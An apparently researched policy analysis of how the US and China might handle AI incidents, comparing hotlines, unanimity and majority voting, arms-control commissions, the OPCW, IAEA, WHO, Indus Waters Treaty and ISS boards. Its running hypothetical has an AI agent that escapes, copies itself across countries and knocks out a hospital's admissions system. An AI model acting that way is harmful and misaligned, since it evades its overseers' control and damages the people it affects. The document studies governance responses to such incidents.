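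The Defense Telephone Link followed in 2008. Its main publicly known success dates from 2020, when American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly reassured his counterpart that none was coming. A call on the link requires 48 hours' notice, according to Elmgren and Koh. That delay may be acceptable for a conversation that generals can schedule, but a hospital whose admissions system had failed would be without it for two days before the two sides spoke.

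Hotlines are hard to judge, as Ruhl says, because governments classify most crisis communications and nobody can observe how the same crisis would have gone without one. A call that prevented a war may still be secret, and officials may also have kept quiet about failures.

### Unanswered calls

In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia. In 2001, a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the hotline between Washington and Beijing went unanswered both times. Kimmel recounts that when a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States in 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried the Defense Telephone Link, but the Chinese military did not connect him.

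Sources disagree about whether China formally suspended the military line. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, Beijing suspended it after Pelosi's visit and agreed in November 2023 to reopen it. Elmgren and Koh maintain that China never formally suspended the line but made it just as unusable for American officials by cancelling the military talks around it.

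A body that decides nothing jointly cannot deadlock over a decision, but either member can still shut down communication. A government can refuse to take a call as a way of showing anger, and the refusal has most effect when the other side badly wants to talk. The 1999 case is particularly discouraging because it resembles the hospital case. In 1999, the country responsible for the damage was calling to explain, and the injured country did not answer.

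One response is to keep political leaders out of the first exchange. A written notice from one technical office to another can arrive even if a minister is refusing calls, and the hospital's technicians can use the addresses in it whether or not anyone replies. The risk reduction centres sent notices in roughly this way. Routine use should help too, because an office that exchanges messages every week would have to break a habit to stop.

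Civilian hosts offer only limited protection against suspension. In August 2022 China also suspended talks on climate change and law enforcement, neither a military subject. Elmgren and Koh accept that no US-China channel is immune to political shocks. They put more weight on both governments seeing a similar danger, because a government that needs the warnings itself has less reason to trade them for concessions. That is plausible for thefts and runaway agents that could hurt either country, but less convincing when one country suffers all the damage.

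The dispute over chips tests this reply. Xiao asked governments in September to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, whereas MacCarthy and Schonander want the two subjects handled separately. No public evidence connects Washington's chip restriction of 16 November to the lack of news about the AI exchange due that month. Military contacts, meanwhile, were improving. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments had agreed in September to speed up work on crisis communication, and UA.News reports that a new working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November.

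An unanswered call usually leaves the two governments where they would have been without a voluntary channel. It could leave them worse off if the government whose hospital was attacked had come to expect a warning and took silence as proof that the attack was deliberate. Governments that set up such a channel should therefore agree at the start that silence may only mean the other government does not know about the attack.

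### Who acts on an alert

An alert may also reach an office that cannot act on it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where the people who can test advanced models lack authority over them and the agencies with authority lack the technical skill. In the United States, CAISI has the most experience testing such models, but it is not a regulator, its agreements with developers are voluntary, and it has no control over model releases. The White House removed CAISI's new head in April 2026 after four days in the job. China has several capable technical institutes, but the association that links them does not test models itself, and the foreign ministry cannot direct the security and industrial agencies.

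In the hospital case, an American diplomat might therefore receive a clear warning from Beijing and have CAISI confirm that the traffic came from an American company's agent, but find that nobody on the call could order the company to stop. The government can act when it is determined to. In June 2026 it sent the developer Anthropic an export control order restricting foreign access to two of its models, including Claude Fable 5, which had been released three days earlier. Anthropic then withdrew Fable 5 from public use. But officials had to use trade law to do this, and an agency trying to do the same at night, on a foreign government's word, might well hesitate.

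Critics of the Geneva talks disagree about what went wrong. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political officials, so the discussion drifted into political and trade complaints. Asia Society blames both sides for relying on generalists, and argues that this was the main reason the channel did not survive the change of American administration. On either account, a channel needs technical staff at both ends who can quickly reach someone with authority. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo said that such staff could work within existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. He added that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

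Elmgren and Koh concede that neither country has adequate systems for learning of incidents from its own companies. They would start anyway, because setting up the channel will take time and AI is advancing quickly. Asia Society also hopes the dialogue will push both governments to build the missing institutions. Starting early is reasonable if officials use the first exchanges to find out whom they would have to call at home. An alert can also help even if the sender's government does nothing more, since the country receiving it can disconnect its own systems. But if copies of the agent are running in both countries, disconnecting one network does not stop the copies on others.

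Some American critics of China suspect that talks will be worse than useless. Kimmel, who favours talking, grants that both governments may want to look responsible while doing nothing, or to put off binding rules. A more demanding agreement might not avoid this. In 2015 Xi and the American government agreed not to support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, but the promise did not last, and neither side trusted the other to judge what a hacker intended. A voluntary warning line requires no such promise, and each government can count the useful notices it has received.

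## Act together only when every member consents

If an AI agent had copies running in both the United States and China, each government would have to order companies on its own soil to shut it down, and no higher authority could make either government do so. The case for requiring consent starts from this fact. A government will probably carry out a shutdown it has agreed to, but may not carry out one it voted against. A great power is also unlikely to join a body that can outvote it on security, or to stay in one after losing a vote that matters. On this view, a veto does the body little harm, because the members would never have carried out the decisions it blocks.

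### Decisions that nobody can enforce

Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, model this argument. A group of governments faces a series of proposals, each of which works only if every government takes part. Taking part brings each government a benefit *B* and a burden that is either smaller or larger than *B*, and each knows only its own burden. The governments choose a voting rule before they know which future proposals they will favor. If a court could enforce the votes, some form of majority rule would usually be best.

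In one example with two governments, *B* is 1, the low cost is 0.5 and the high cost is 1.2. If one government is willing and the other reluctant, acting gains the first 0.5 and costs the second 0.2, so together they are 0.3 better off. The best rule would therefore let either government commit both. Without a court, however, the reluctant government can save 0.2 by ignoring the decision. It complies only if the future cooperation it would lose is worth at least as much:

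*θ*ₕ − *B* ≤ *δU* / (1 − *δ*)

Here *θ*ₕ is the high cost, *U* is a government's average gain per decision, and *δ* is the value today of one unit gained at the next decision. If each government is willing half the time, independently of the other, *U* is 0.2 and the rule holds if *δ* is at least 0.5. Below that level, unanimity is the best rule that still holds. It yields only 0.125 per decision but needs no enforcement, because the governments act only when both want to.

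A body that seldom makes decisions has a low *δ*. If a government values a gain next year at 90% of the same gain today, *δ* falls to 0.5 when decisions are about six and a half years apart. A body that handled one grave AI incident a decade could not sustain a rule that lets members be outvoted. If one incident has ten times the usual stakes, the reluctant government saves 2 by defecting, while future cooperation is worth no more than before. The body can then sustain the rule only if it makes a decision at least every eleven months or so.

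Maggi and Morelli find that for a middle range of *δ* the best arrangement is unanimity on high-stakes issues and majority voting on the rest, roughly as in the European Union. Requiring a larger majority does not help, because an outvoted government saves the same amount by defecting no matter how many others voted against it.

Other results in the model favour majority voting. Payments to the losing side make it easier to sustain, and so does similarity between members, because cooperation is then worth more to each of them. The United States and China share some concerns about AI. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. But the documents were collected in April 2024, and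 the American government has since rescinded the executive order that supplied much of the US material. Two governments can also worry about the same dangers and still disagree about shutting down a particular company's model.

The model assumes that governments carry out each decision immediately, so a government that agrees has no time to change its mind. This limitation matters for the cases below because a treaty requires compliance over decades, and a government that consents at the start may not keep complying.

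### Which organisations choose unanimity

In *Balancing design objectives*, Blake and Payton (2015) collected the founding voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations, about 80% of those created between 1944 and 2005. They classified the rule in each organisation's highest body as unanimity, majority or weighted voting, in which some members have more votes than others. They also estimated how the choice of rule varied with the organisation's subject and membership.

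A focus on international security raised the predicted probability of unanimity by 48 percentage points. Other things equal, the probability fell as the number of founding members rose, from about 50% with five to 25% with fifteen and close to zero above forty. Whether a state joins can also depend on getting a veto. Australia, the only developed country among the founders of the International Bauxite Association, obtained unanimity voting as a condition of its membership.

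The findings on great powers are less favourable to the consent view. Having a major power among the founders made weighted voting 8 points more likely. Great powers join bodies that can outvote them, particularly when they hold enough votes to make this rare, as the United States does in the International Monetary Fund. Washington and Beijing could not use that compromise in a two-member body, because giving either of them more votes would give it control. The data set excludes two-member bodies, and it records which rules states chose, which is weaker evidence than a record of what they refused or whether they later complied.

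### What Washington and Beijing say about being bound

Trump's rejection of "globalist regulation" in Shenzhen went further than demanding a veto. He said the United States "won't allow that to happen, frankly", according to News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that he has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold his country back in its race with China. A government with this view might refuse binding rules even if it could veto every decision made under them.

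Xi sounds more welcoming, and in July he called for shared governance rules and technical standards (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). China prefers the United Nations as the main channel, but it has a veto in the Security Council, so this preference does not mean it would accept being outvoted on security. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours reciprocal reporting of safety incidents but says China would not accept "being folded passively into" compliance frameworks that the United States defines alone. The survey of Chinese experts that quotes her, aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, notes that such views are not official policy.

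Neither government is known to have offered to let others decide what happens to its companies' models. If the two ever create a body with that power, it will almost certainly require both to consent, so the way earlier bodies with the same rule handled disputes is relevant.

### The Standing Consultative Commission and the Krasnoyarsk radar

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972, mainly to oversee the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Standing Consultative Commission* (1972) required it to meet at least twice a year and allowed either side's commissioner to call an extra session. Its regulations let either commissioner raise any matter within the commission's remit and kept the proceedings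 private unless both agreed to publish. The commission had no arbiter, so it could settle only what both governments accepted.

Two American commissioners, Robert Buchheim and his predecessor Sidney Graybeal, described its work at a closed hearing, later declassified as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). In 1973 American intelligence noticed unusual silos under construction at Soviet missile sites. If the silos were for additional missiles, they would have broken the interim agreement. The Soviet side said they were launch-control posts, and after several years of discussion and further intelligence the Americans accepted this and closed the matter.

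At about the same time, the Americans suspected that the Soviet military was using an anti-aircraft radar to track ballistic missiles, possibly as a step towards a banned missile defence. The Soviet side denied any violation, but the activity stopped soon after the Americans raised it. In 1976 the Soviet side admitted that it had not finished dismantling 41 old missile launchers on time. It promised to finish by 1 June and to let no more submarines carrying the replacement missiles begin sea trials before then, and it kept both promises.

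The SS-19 missile was harder to deal with. The interim agreement prohibited converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but the two sides had never agreed on what "heavy" meant. On the last day of negotiations the Americans announced their own definition, which the Soviet side rejected. When the larger SS-19 appeared, the Americans could complain but could not show a violation. The commission put the question aside, and the negotiators of the next treaty, SALT II, settled it with limits on weight. The same kind of argument could arise over "SI incident", which is also undefined.

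Buchheim and Graybeal both thought the commission worked well. They were speaking while the administration was seeking Senate approval of SALT II, and Buchheim still held the post, so he in particular had reason to stress the successes. The cases they described were also fairly easy to settle, because an explanation or a small change of practice was enough.

In July 1983 American intelligence detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, but this site was almost 3,000 miles from the northeastern Soviet border, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, told his counterpart Viktor Starodubov that the radar violated the treaty. The Soviet government claimed that it was for tracking space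 vehicles, but a secret American report described in The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* concluded that it could not do that.

By then many officials in the Reagan administration wanted to abandon the commission. "The SCC is a technical forum to deal with ambiguities," Assistant Defense Secretary Richard Perle said in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. "The problem is violations." Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, argues that the administration played down the commission throughout its first term and that public accusations of cheating further restricted useful talks. Routine work still continued. The American agenda for October 1985, in the CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document*, includes a Soviet proposal on how to dismantle submarine missile launchers.

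The US State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988* shows that when the two governments reviewed the treaty in August 1988, the American delegation had instructions to seek the radar's dismantling but to "refrain from entering into negotiations" on outstanding issues. The review stalled, and Washington tied progress in other arms talks to the radar. According to Asia Times, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev then offered to turn the site into an international space research centre, but the new Bush administration wanted more. In October 1989, six years after the radar's discovery, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted the violation and announced that the radar would be demolished.

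### The Special Verification Commission and the 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its Special Verification Commission met whenever either side asked, but it too needed both sides' agreement to act. In its early years it settled practical questions of inspection, such as how American inspectors watching the gate of the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk could X-ray the containers that left. The factory made a permitted missile with a stage that looked like part of a banned one.

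The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, and the commission did not meet between 2003 and 2016. In 2013 the United States privately told Russia that it suspected tests of a banned cruise missile, and in 2014 it made the accusation public. Russia denied it and complained that the Americans had not said clearly which missile they meant. The commission met in November 2016 and December 2017 without resolving the dispute.

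By late 2017 the Americans had publicly named the missile as the 9M729. Russia acknowledged that it existed but said it could fly only 480 kilometres. American intelligence officials said Russia had first tested it over a longer distance from a fixed launcher, a kind of test the treaty allowed for some other missiles, and then over a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Russia also complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. In January 2019 Russia displayed the 9M729's launcher and container to foreign officers. American officials stayed away, arguing that a stationary display could not show how far the missile flew. The United States left the treaty that August.

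An agreed inspection might have narrowed the dispute, but by then neither side had the right to inspect. The United States also wanted Russia to destroy a weapon it had already deployed, a far bigger demand than asking for an explanation or a change in testing.

### The Bilateral Consultative Commission and the end of New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Its Bilateral Consultative Commission normally met twice a year, in private, and could adjust technical procedures if both sides agreed. Each year it decided which missile tests the two countries would exchange flight data on. It did not settle a long-running Russian complaint about American submarine launch tubes and B-52 bombers. The United States said it had converted them so they could no longer carry nuclear weapons, but Russia said its inspectors could not confirm that the conversions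 were irreversible.

The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the Americans tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia closed its sites to inspectors, saying that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. The commission was to discuss the problem in Cairo from 29 November, but Russia called off the meeting the day before, citing American policy on Ukraine among its reasons. The commission stopped functioning after Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

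Russia did not have to veto anything. It prevented a decision by staying away, although the treaty required both sides to meet.

### Korea's Military Armistice Commission

The armistice of July 1953 created a commission of ten officers to supervise the ceasefire in Korea and settle violations by negotiation. The US-led United Nations Command appointed five, and the North Korean and Chinese commanders together appointed the other five. The commission had no chairman to break a tie. Either side could end a recess at 24 hours' notice, and the senior officer on either side could send joint observer teams to investigate in the demilitarized zone. But those teams needed officers from both sides, and joint investigations had stopped by the late 1960s.

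Plenary meetings often consisted of accusations, but the commission also gave enemies without diplomatic relations a place to bargain. After North Korea seized the American intelligence ship *Pueblo* in January 1968, the American senior member met his North Korean counterpart privately for months. That December, Major General Gilbert Woodward won the release of the 82 surviving crew members by signing a confession of spying that he had publicly called false just beforehand.

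The two sides reached a faster settlement after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in August 1976, during a dispute over trimming a tree. Three days later, the United Nations Command returned with a large force and cut the tree down. Kim Il-sung sent a message of regret through the commission, and on 6 September, 19 days after the killings, the two sides agreed to divide the area where their guards had mixed. Both armies had been on alert, and the division required neither side to give up much.

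In March 1991 the United Nations Command named a South Korean general as its senior member on the armistice commission. North Korea refused to deal with him, arguing that South Korea had not signed the armistice, and attended no more plenary meetings. It withdrew its delegation in 1994, and China followed later that year. Under the armistice each side chose its own officers, so North Korea had no formal veto over the appointment, but it could block the commission's work by leaving. Officers from the two sides resumed meeting in 1998, outside the commission.

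### Was the decision rule to blame?

The Standing Consultative Commission used the same rule when it settled the disputes of the 1970s and when it failed to settle the one over the Krasnoyarsk radar. Relations between the two governments had changed, and so had the size of the concession. Both probably mattered, and their effects can't be separated in this case. But the Soviet Union dismantled the radar after its leadership changed policy, while the commission's rule stayed the same.

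It is also hard to see which other rule would have helped. An independent arbiter might have ruled against the Soviet Union in 1984, which could have strengthened the critics in Moscow, but it could not have demolished the radar itself. In the 9M729 dispute, an arbiter would have needed access to Russian test records or missiles, which only Russia could grant. No voting rule makes an absent member carry out a decision. The consent rule did contribute to the SS-19 dispute, because needing both sides' agreement let the negotiators leave "heavy" undefined, though the alternative may have been no agreement at all.

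Confidentiality helped most when a government was willing to change course. The Soviet military could stop using the anti-aircraft radar without admitting anything, and Graybeal told the senators that privacy kept outsiders from immediately declaring a violation whenever the commission discussed an unclear case. But confidentiality itself depended on continued consent. Graybeal explained that, despite the regulations, neither commissioner could stop the American government from publishing.

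Secrecy also has drawbacks. While the United States withheld details of the 9M729 to protect its sources, Russia could claim not to know which missile the Americans meant. Other countries learned little from closed talks that affected them. In 1986 a British member of parliament asked what his government had done to have the commission evaluate the Krasnoyarsk radar. The minister answered that Britain did not take part and that the proceedings were confidential (Hansard, 1986). The Soviet admission came after years of public pressure, which suggests that privacy is less useful once a violation is clear and the violator will not correct it.

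### From months to hours

A consent-based AI body could copy much from these commissions, including named officials who know each other, either side's right to call a meeting, and private talks in which a government can correct a mistake without admitting it. It would work best for incidents like the silos and the late dismantling, where the other side needs an explanation or an easy remedy. If an American company's AI agent had escaped by accident, the American government would usually want it stopped too and would readily consent. If the agent belonged to an intelligence service, or stopping it meant withdrawing a company's most profitable model, consent would be harder to get, as it was over Krasnoyarsk.

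The arms control commissions could take their time because weapons programs moved slowly and delay mostly preserved the existing situation. The Krasnoyarsk radar was still under construction when the Americans found it, and the Soviet Union never finished it. Years of fruitless talks did serious political damage but left no city undefended. In the hospital case, the admissions system is already down and the agent may be copying itself while the officials talk, so delay can make the harm much worse.

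The older procedures would also be too slow, even between cooperative governments. Before an American commissioner could raise a suspected violation, an interagency group studied the intelligence and the president decided whether to ask about it. A body for AI incidents would need officials on duty who could ask about an incident immediately and agree to limited steps, such as isolating a server, during the same call. Washington and Beijing would have to give them that authority in advance. For larger steps, such as suspending a widely used model, the officials would still need approval from senior officials in both capitals, and the model would keep running until both approved.

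## Let a majority or an independent authority decide

When two governments consider whether to suspend a widely used model, the developer's government is also protecting its own company. It would lose the most from a suspension, and its investigators hold most of the evidence about what went wrong. Opponents of the veto argue that, just as a court would not put a defendant on the jury because he knew the facts best, the member whose system caused the harm should explain itself and then let others decide.

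Diplomats have tried before to stop states from blocking decisions about themselves. The UN Charter requires a Security Council member that is party to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on sanctions or force. Members have mostly ignored the requirement for decades. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, which worked by consensus, agreed in January 1992 that it could act against clear and gross violations without the consent of the state concerned, and it suspended Yugoslavia that July.

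Suppose one member of the earlier five-member body always votes no because its own company built the model, while the other four each still read the evidence correctly 80% of the time. If three votes are enough, three of those four must agree, and the body acts on 82% of real incidents, compared with 94% when all five vote on the evidence. If the body requires two-thirds, or four votes, all four must agree and the figure drops to 41%. Excluding the interested member and requiring two-thirds of the remaining four brings it back to 82%, and the body then acts on about 3% of false alarms. Exclusion therefore matters most in bodies that require large majorities.

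In a body of two, excluding one member makes the other the sole judge. That is no improvement if the injured country also has something to gain, as country B did when a false alert halted its rival's model. Removing the veto from a two-member body therefore requires someone from outside.

### Who could order what under the AI proposals

The most detailed draft treaty on advanced AI keeps the veto. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose researchers fear that AI far beyond human ability would cause human extinction. The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that some existing models already exceed. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would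 govern the agreement by consensus, so either country could block the inspection of a suspected site, even one of its own. Under the chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, such an inspection goes ahead unless that treaty's executive council votes to stop it.

A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work, and either government could veto its decisions. The director-general could change the limits on training, chip clusters or research immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The draft is unclear about whether one government could veto the change within those 30 days.

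The veto works in the opposite direction for medium-sized training runs, which an American and a Chinese inspector must both approve in writing before they start. Either government can therefore stop the other's project by refusing to sign. The technical body can also pause a run if the model shows worrying abilities. But these powers cover training, and the hospital's agent may be running on a finished model. A country with a complaint would get an acknowledgement within 36 hours and an explanation within five days. It could then go to the Council, though the draft provides no court above it. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that no agreement can work without both the United States and China. They also expect each country to use its own intelligence services to check the other.

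A different rule appears in Article III of a draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the same institute. The treaty would create an international agency whose council first seeks consensus. If the members still disagree after 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. This would remove the veto in a council of ten, but in a council of two either member could still block a decision by voting against it.

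The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in which countries would have votes in proportion to their investment. He defines AGI as AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people. His plan, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is modelled on Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, eight other founding countries would share 15%, countries that refrain from training their own frontier models would share 10%, and other members could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority of the votes, but deploying a model, declaring a country in bad standing and enforcing the agreement would need two-thirds.

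On these figures nothing can pass without the United States, because everyone else together holds 48%. The plan leaves a veto only to the country where the model in question is most likely to have been built. The two-thirds rule for major decisions may not restrain the United States much. If only equity held by voting countries counts, then before anyone buys the remaining 23% the United States has 52 of at most 77 votes, or 67.5%, and can make even major decisions alone. MacAskill's summary prevents this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. His draft treaty text omits that condition and provides no appeal.

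MacAskill proposes safeguards in case a powerful member ignores a vote. Leaders of every founding country would have access to switches to shut down the project's data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, so that no country could run it elsewhere without the others. But half of the computing power would be on American soil, where American soldiers could reach it first. China could join only as a later investor with a share of at most 23%, too little to block even a major decision, so it is hard to see why China would join. MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong and offers them so that others can criticise them.

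Other proposals give the authority to international bodies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a plan by Robinson for a UN-convened International Artificial Intelligence Agency, which the United States and China would begin negotiating at once and establish in an initial form by 2028. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would let a network of national AI safety institutes pause development if audits found unacceptable risks. Both plans would still need rules on whether one institute or government can delay a pause, and whether a company can keep its model running while it appeals. Suspending the order during an appeal would defeat the purpose of an emergency shutdown, so the order would have to stay in force while a panel quickly heard the appeal.

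### Votes on chemical weapons in Syria

The clearest example of rivals outvoting each other on a question of blame comes from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN-OPCW investigation to establish who was using chemical weapons in Syria's civil war. Russia, Syria's ally, ended the investigation by vetoing its renewal in the autumn of 2017.

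No state has a veto in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). If members cannot reach consensus on a question of substance within 24 hours, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide it, and abstentions do not count. In June 2018 Britain proposed that the organisation's own staff should identify who was responsible for chemical attacks, and members agreed by 82 votes to 24, over the objections of Russia, Iran and Syria. That November Russia and its supporters opposed the budget that would pay for this work, but it passed by 99 votes to 27.

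Syria refused to deal with the new investigators, who worked from samples, witnesses and satellite images. In April 2020 they concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) reports that a year later the members voted to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the organisation, the first time they had done this to any member. SpaceWar reports 87 votes in favour, 15 against and 34 abstentions, with Russia, China and Iran among the opponents. The motion won 85% of the vote, excluding abstentions, but fewer than half of the 193 member states supported it.

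Russia told the Security Council soon afterwards that the vote violated the Convention's norms and the longstanding practice of consensus, according to a United Nations meeting summary. The first complaint is weak, because the Convention expressly provides for votes. The second is stronger, because members had settled most questions without voting, and a body that starts to vote on its hardest cases may find it harder to agree on easier ones.

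DW's *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog* (2021) called the suspension largely symbolic. Syria lost some standing, but the suspension did not make the government reveal its remaining weapons. Real cooperation began only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

The 2018 vote achieved more, because the OPCW's own staff could carry it out. A majority could similarly authorize an investigation of the hospital incident, since the hospital has the damaged servers and could give them to investigators whether or not the developer's country agreed. But a finding can take a long time without the accused government's help. The investigators reported on the Ltamenah attacks less than two years after they got their mandate, but three years after the attacks. An AI agent can copy itself, and its developer can delete the logs, in much less time.

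### Reporting a country to the Security Council

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. If they find a breach, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors can declare it by a simple majority of those voting and report it to the UN Security Council. The Council then decides separately whether to impose sanctions, which any of its five permanent members can veto.

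In September 2005 the Board voted 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions, to find that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, but it did not yet report the case to the UN Security Council. Russia and China abstained. Western governments spent the next four months persuading them, and in February 2006 both supported a resolution to report Iran, which passed 27 to 3. The Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran that December.

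In 2011 the Board voted to report Syria to the Security Council over a building that Israel had bombed in 2007 and that the agency considered very likely to have been an undeclared reactor. The resolution passed by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, and this time Russia and China voted against it. The Security Council took no action.

The Board needed just a simple majority both times, but only the case that Russia and China supported led to sanctions. The four months of persuasion over Iran probably mattered more than the voting rule. Still, the rule gave Western governments leverage, because they could have reported Iran without Russia and China and left those two to defend Iran in public.

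### One official with the power to declare an emergency

Governments gave the World Health Organization (WHO) a faster procedure. Its director-general can declare a public health emergency of international concern after consulting a committee of experts, and does not have to follow their advice. The country where the outbreak began can present its case but cannot veto the declaration.

On 22 and 23 January 2020 the World Health Organization's emergency committee met to discuss a new coronavirus in Wuhan, China. Its members were almost evenly divided over whether to recommend declaring an emergency, partly because doctors had found few cases outside China. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the director-general, did not declare one. He flew to Beijing and met Xi Jinping on 28 January. Two days later the committee met again and changed its advice, and he declared an emergency. Confirmed cases worldwide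 rose from about 580 to about 7,800 between the two meetings, though part of the increase came from wider testing.

No government had formally blocked anything. Tedros could have acted on 23 January, but he apparently took the experts' division as a reason to wait. In July 2022 another committee leaned nine to six against declaring an emergency over mpox, and he declared one anyway. The same rule applied both times, and it left Tedros to decide how to respond to a divided committee. An AI authority could be given instructions for that situation in advance, such as to order a short suspension whenever its advisers disagree and the possible damage is severe.

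An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, reviewed the response in 2021. It judged that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. It also criticized the many governments that, after the declaration, waited through February to see what would happen. The director-general can raise the alarm and recommend measures, but governments do not have to follow them. Tedros's week of delay therefore mainly harmed countries that would have acted on his word.

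The WHO procedure has attracted interest as a model for AI. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), a report led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, proposes a UN-centred system. It would include joint emergency measures, such as halting a deployment, modelled on the WHO committee. Halting a deployment goes well beyond the WHO's powers. Copying the committee would give an AI authority a way to reach a judgement, but not the power to enforce that judgement, which would have to come from elsewhere.

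### A neutral expert for two rivals

India and Pakistan agreed in the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 to let outsiders settle disagreements over their shared rivers. Two commissioners, one from each country, first try to resolve any question. If they fail, a neutral expert can decide technical matters listed in the treaty, and a court of arbitration takes other disputes. The World Bank, which helped negotiate the treaty, appoints the expert if the two governments cannot agree on one, so neither can block the process by rejecting every candidate.

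In January 2005 Pakistan asked for an expert to rule on the Baglihar dam, which India was building on the Chenab river. Pakistan feared the design would give India too much control over the flow. The World Bank appointed Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss engineer, in May, and he gave his decision in February 2007. He upheld India's choice of gates for releasing water but required a lower dam and less storage. Both governments accepted the decision.

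They had more trouble over two later projects, Kishenganga and Ratle, because in 2016 India asked for a neutral expert to break the tie and Pakistan asked for a court. The World Bank, worried about conflicting decisions, paused both requests that December, then appointed both an expert and a court in October 2022. India refused to take part in the court proceedings. A body for AI incidents could lose time in the same way if its members had to decide whether an escape was a technical fault, which an engineer would assess, or a hostile act, which someone else would assess.

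On 23 April 2025, the day after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India said it was putting the treaty in abeyance until Pakistan stopped supporting terrorism. Pakistan denied involvement in the attack. The court ruled in June that India's announcement did not end its authority over the case, and India rejected the ruling. The treaty has no clause that lets one side suspend it, but neither the court nor the World Bank could make India return to it.

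By then the arrangement had survived two wars and several smaller conflicts, a better record than that of most of the commissions that relied on consent. Lafitte needed 21 months, which was workable because dams take years to build. An expert on AI incidents would need to act much faster, and so would have to be on call, with an appointment agreed in advance and access to the logs.

In the earlier example, adding a neutral expert to break ties made the two-member body more accurate, but only because both members voted on the evidence. If the developer's country always votes no and the injured country always votes yes, the expert decides every case alone and the gain in accuracy disappears. The choice of expert then matters far more than anything else in the rules, and each government will want one who favors its side.

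### A partner that decides when consensus fails

The International Space Station partners let one of their own members, rather than an outsider, break deadlocks. Under the memorandum of understanding that NASA (1998) signed with the Russian Space Agency, a board of the five partner agencies decides by consensus how to operate the station. If the board cannot agree in the time required, its chair, who comes from NASA, can decide any question that is not political. A partner that objects can ask for consultations and need not apply the decision to its own modules until they end.

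The partners treated design changes similarly while building the station. NASA chaired the control board, and Russia could appeal to a committee with one American and one Russian chairman. During the appeal, Russia could leave its modules unchanged while NASA changed its own.

In 2001 the partners disagreed over whether Dennis Tito, an American businessman, could visit the station as a tourist on a Soyuz seat that Russia had sold him. The American, European, Canadian and Japanese agencies objected that he had not finished the training required by the partners' draft guidelines and that the station's crew would be too busy at the time of his visit. Russia asked for an exemption on 20 April, and four days later the Multilateral Coordination Board (2001) granted it unanimously. Tito had to accept limits on where he could go outside the Russian modules, and the partners promised to settle rules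 for future visitors by June.

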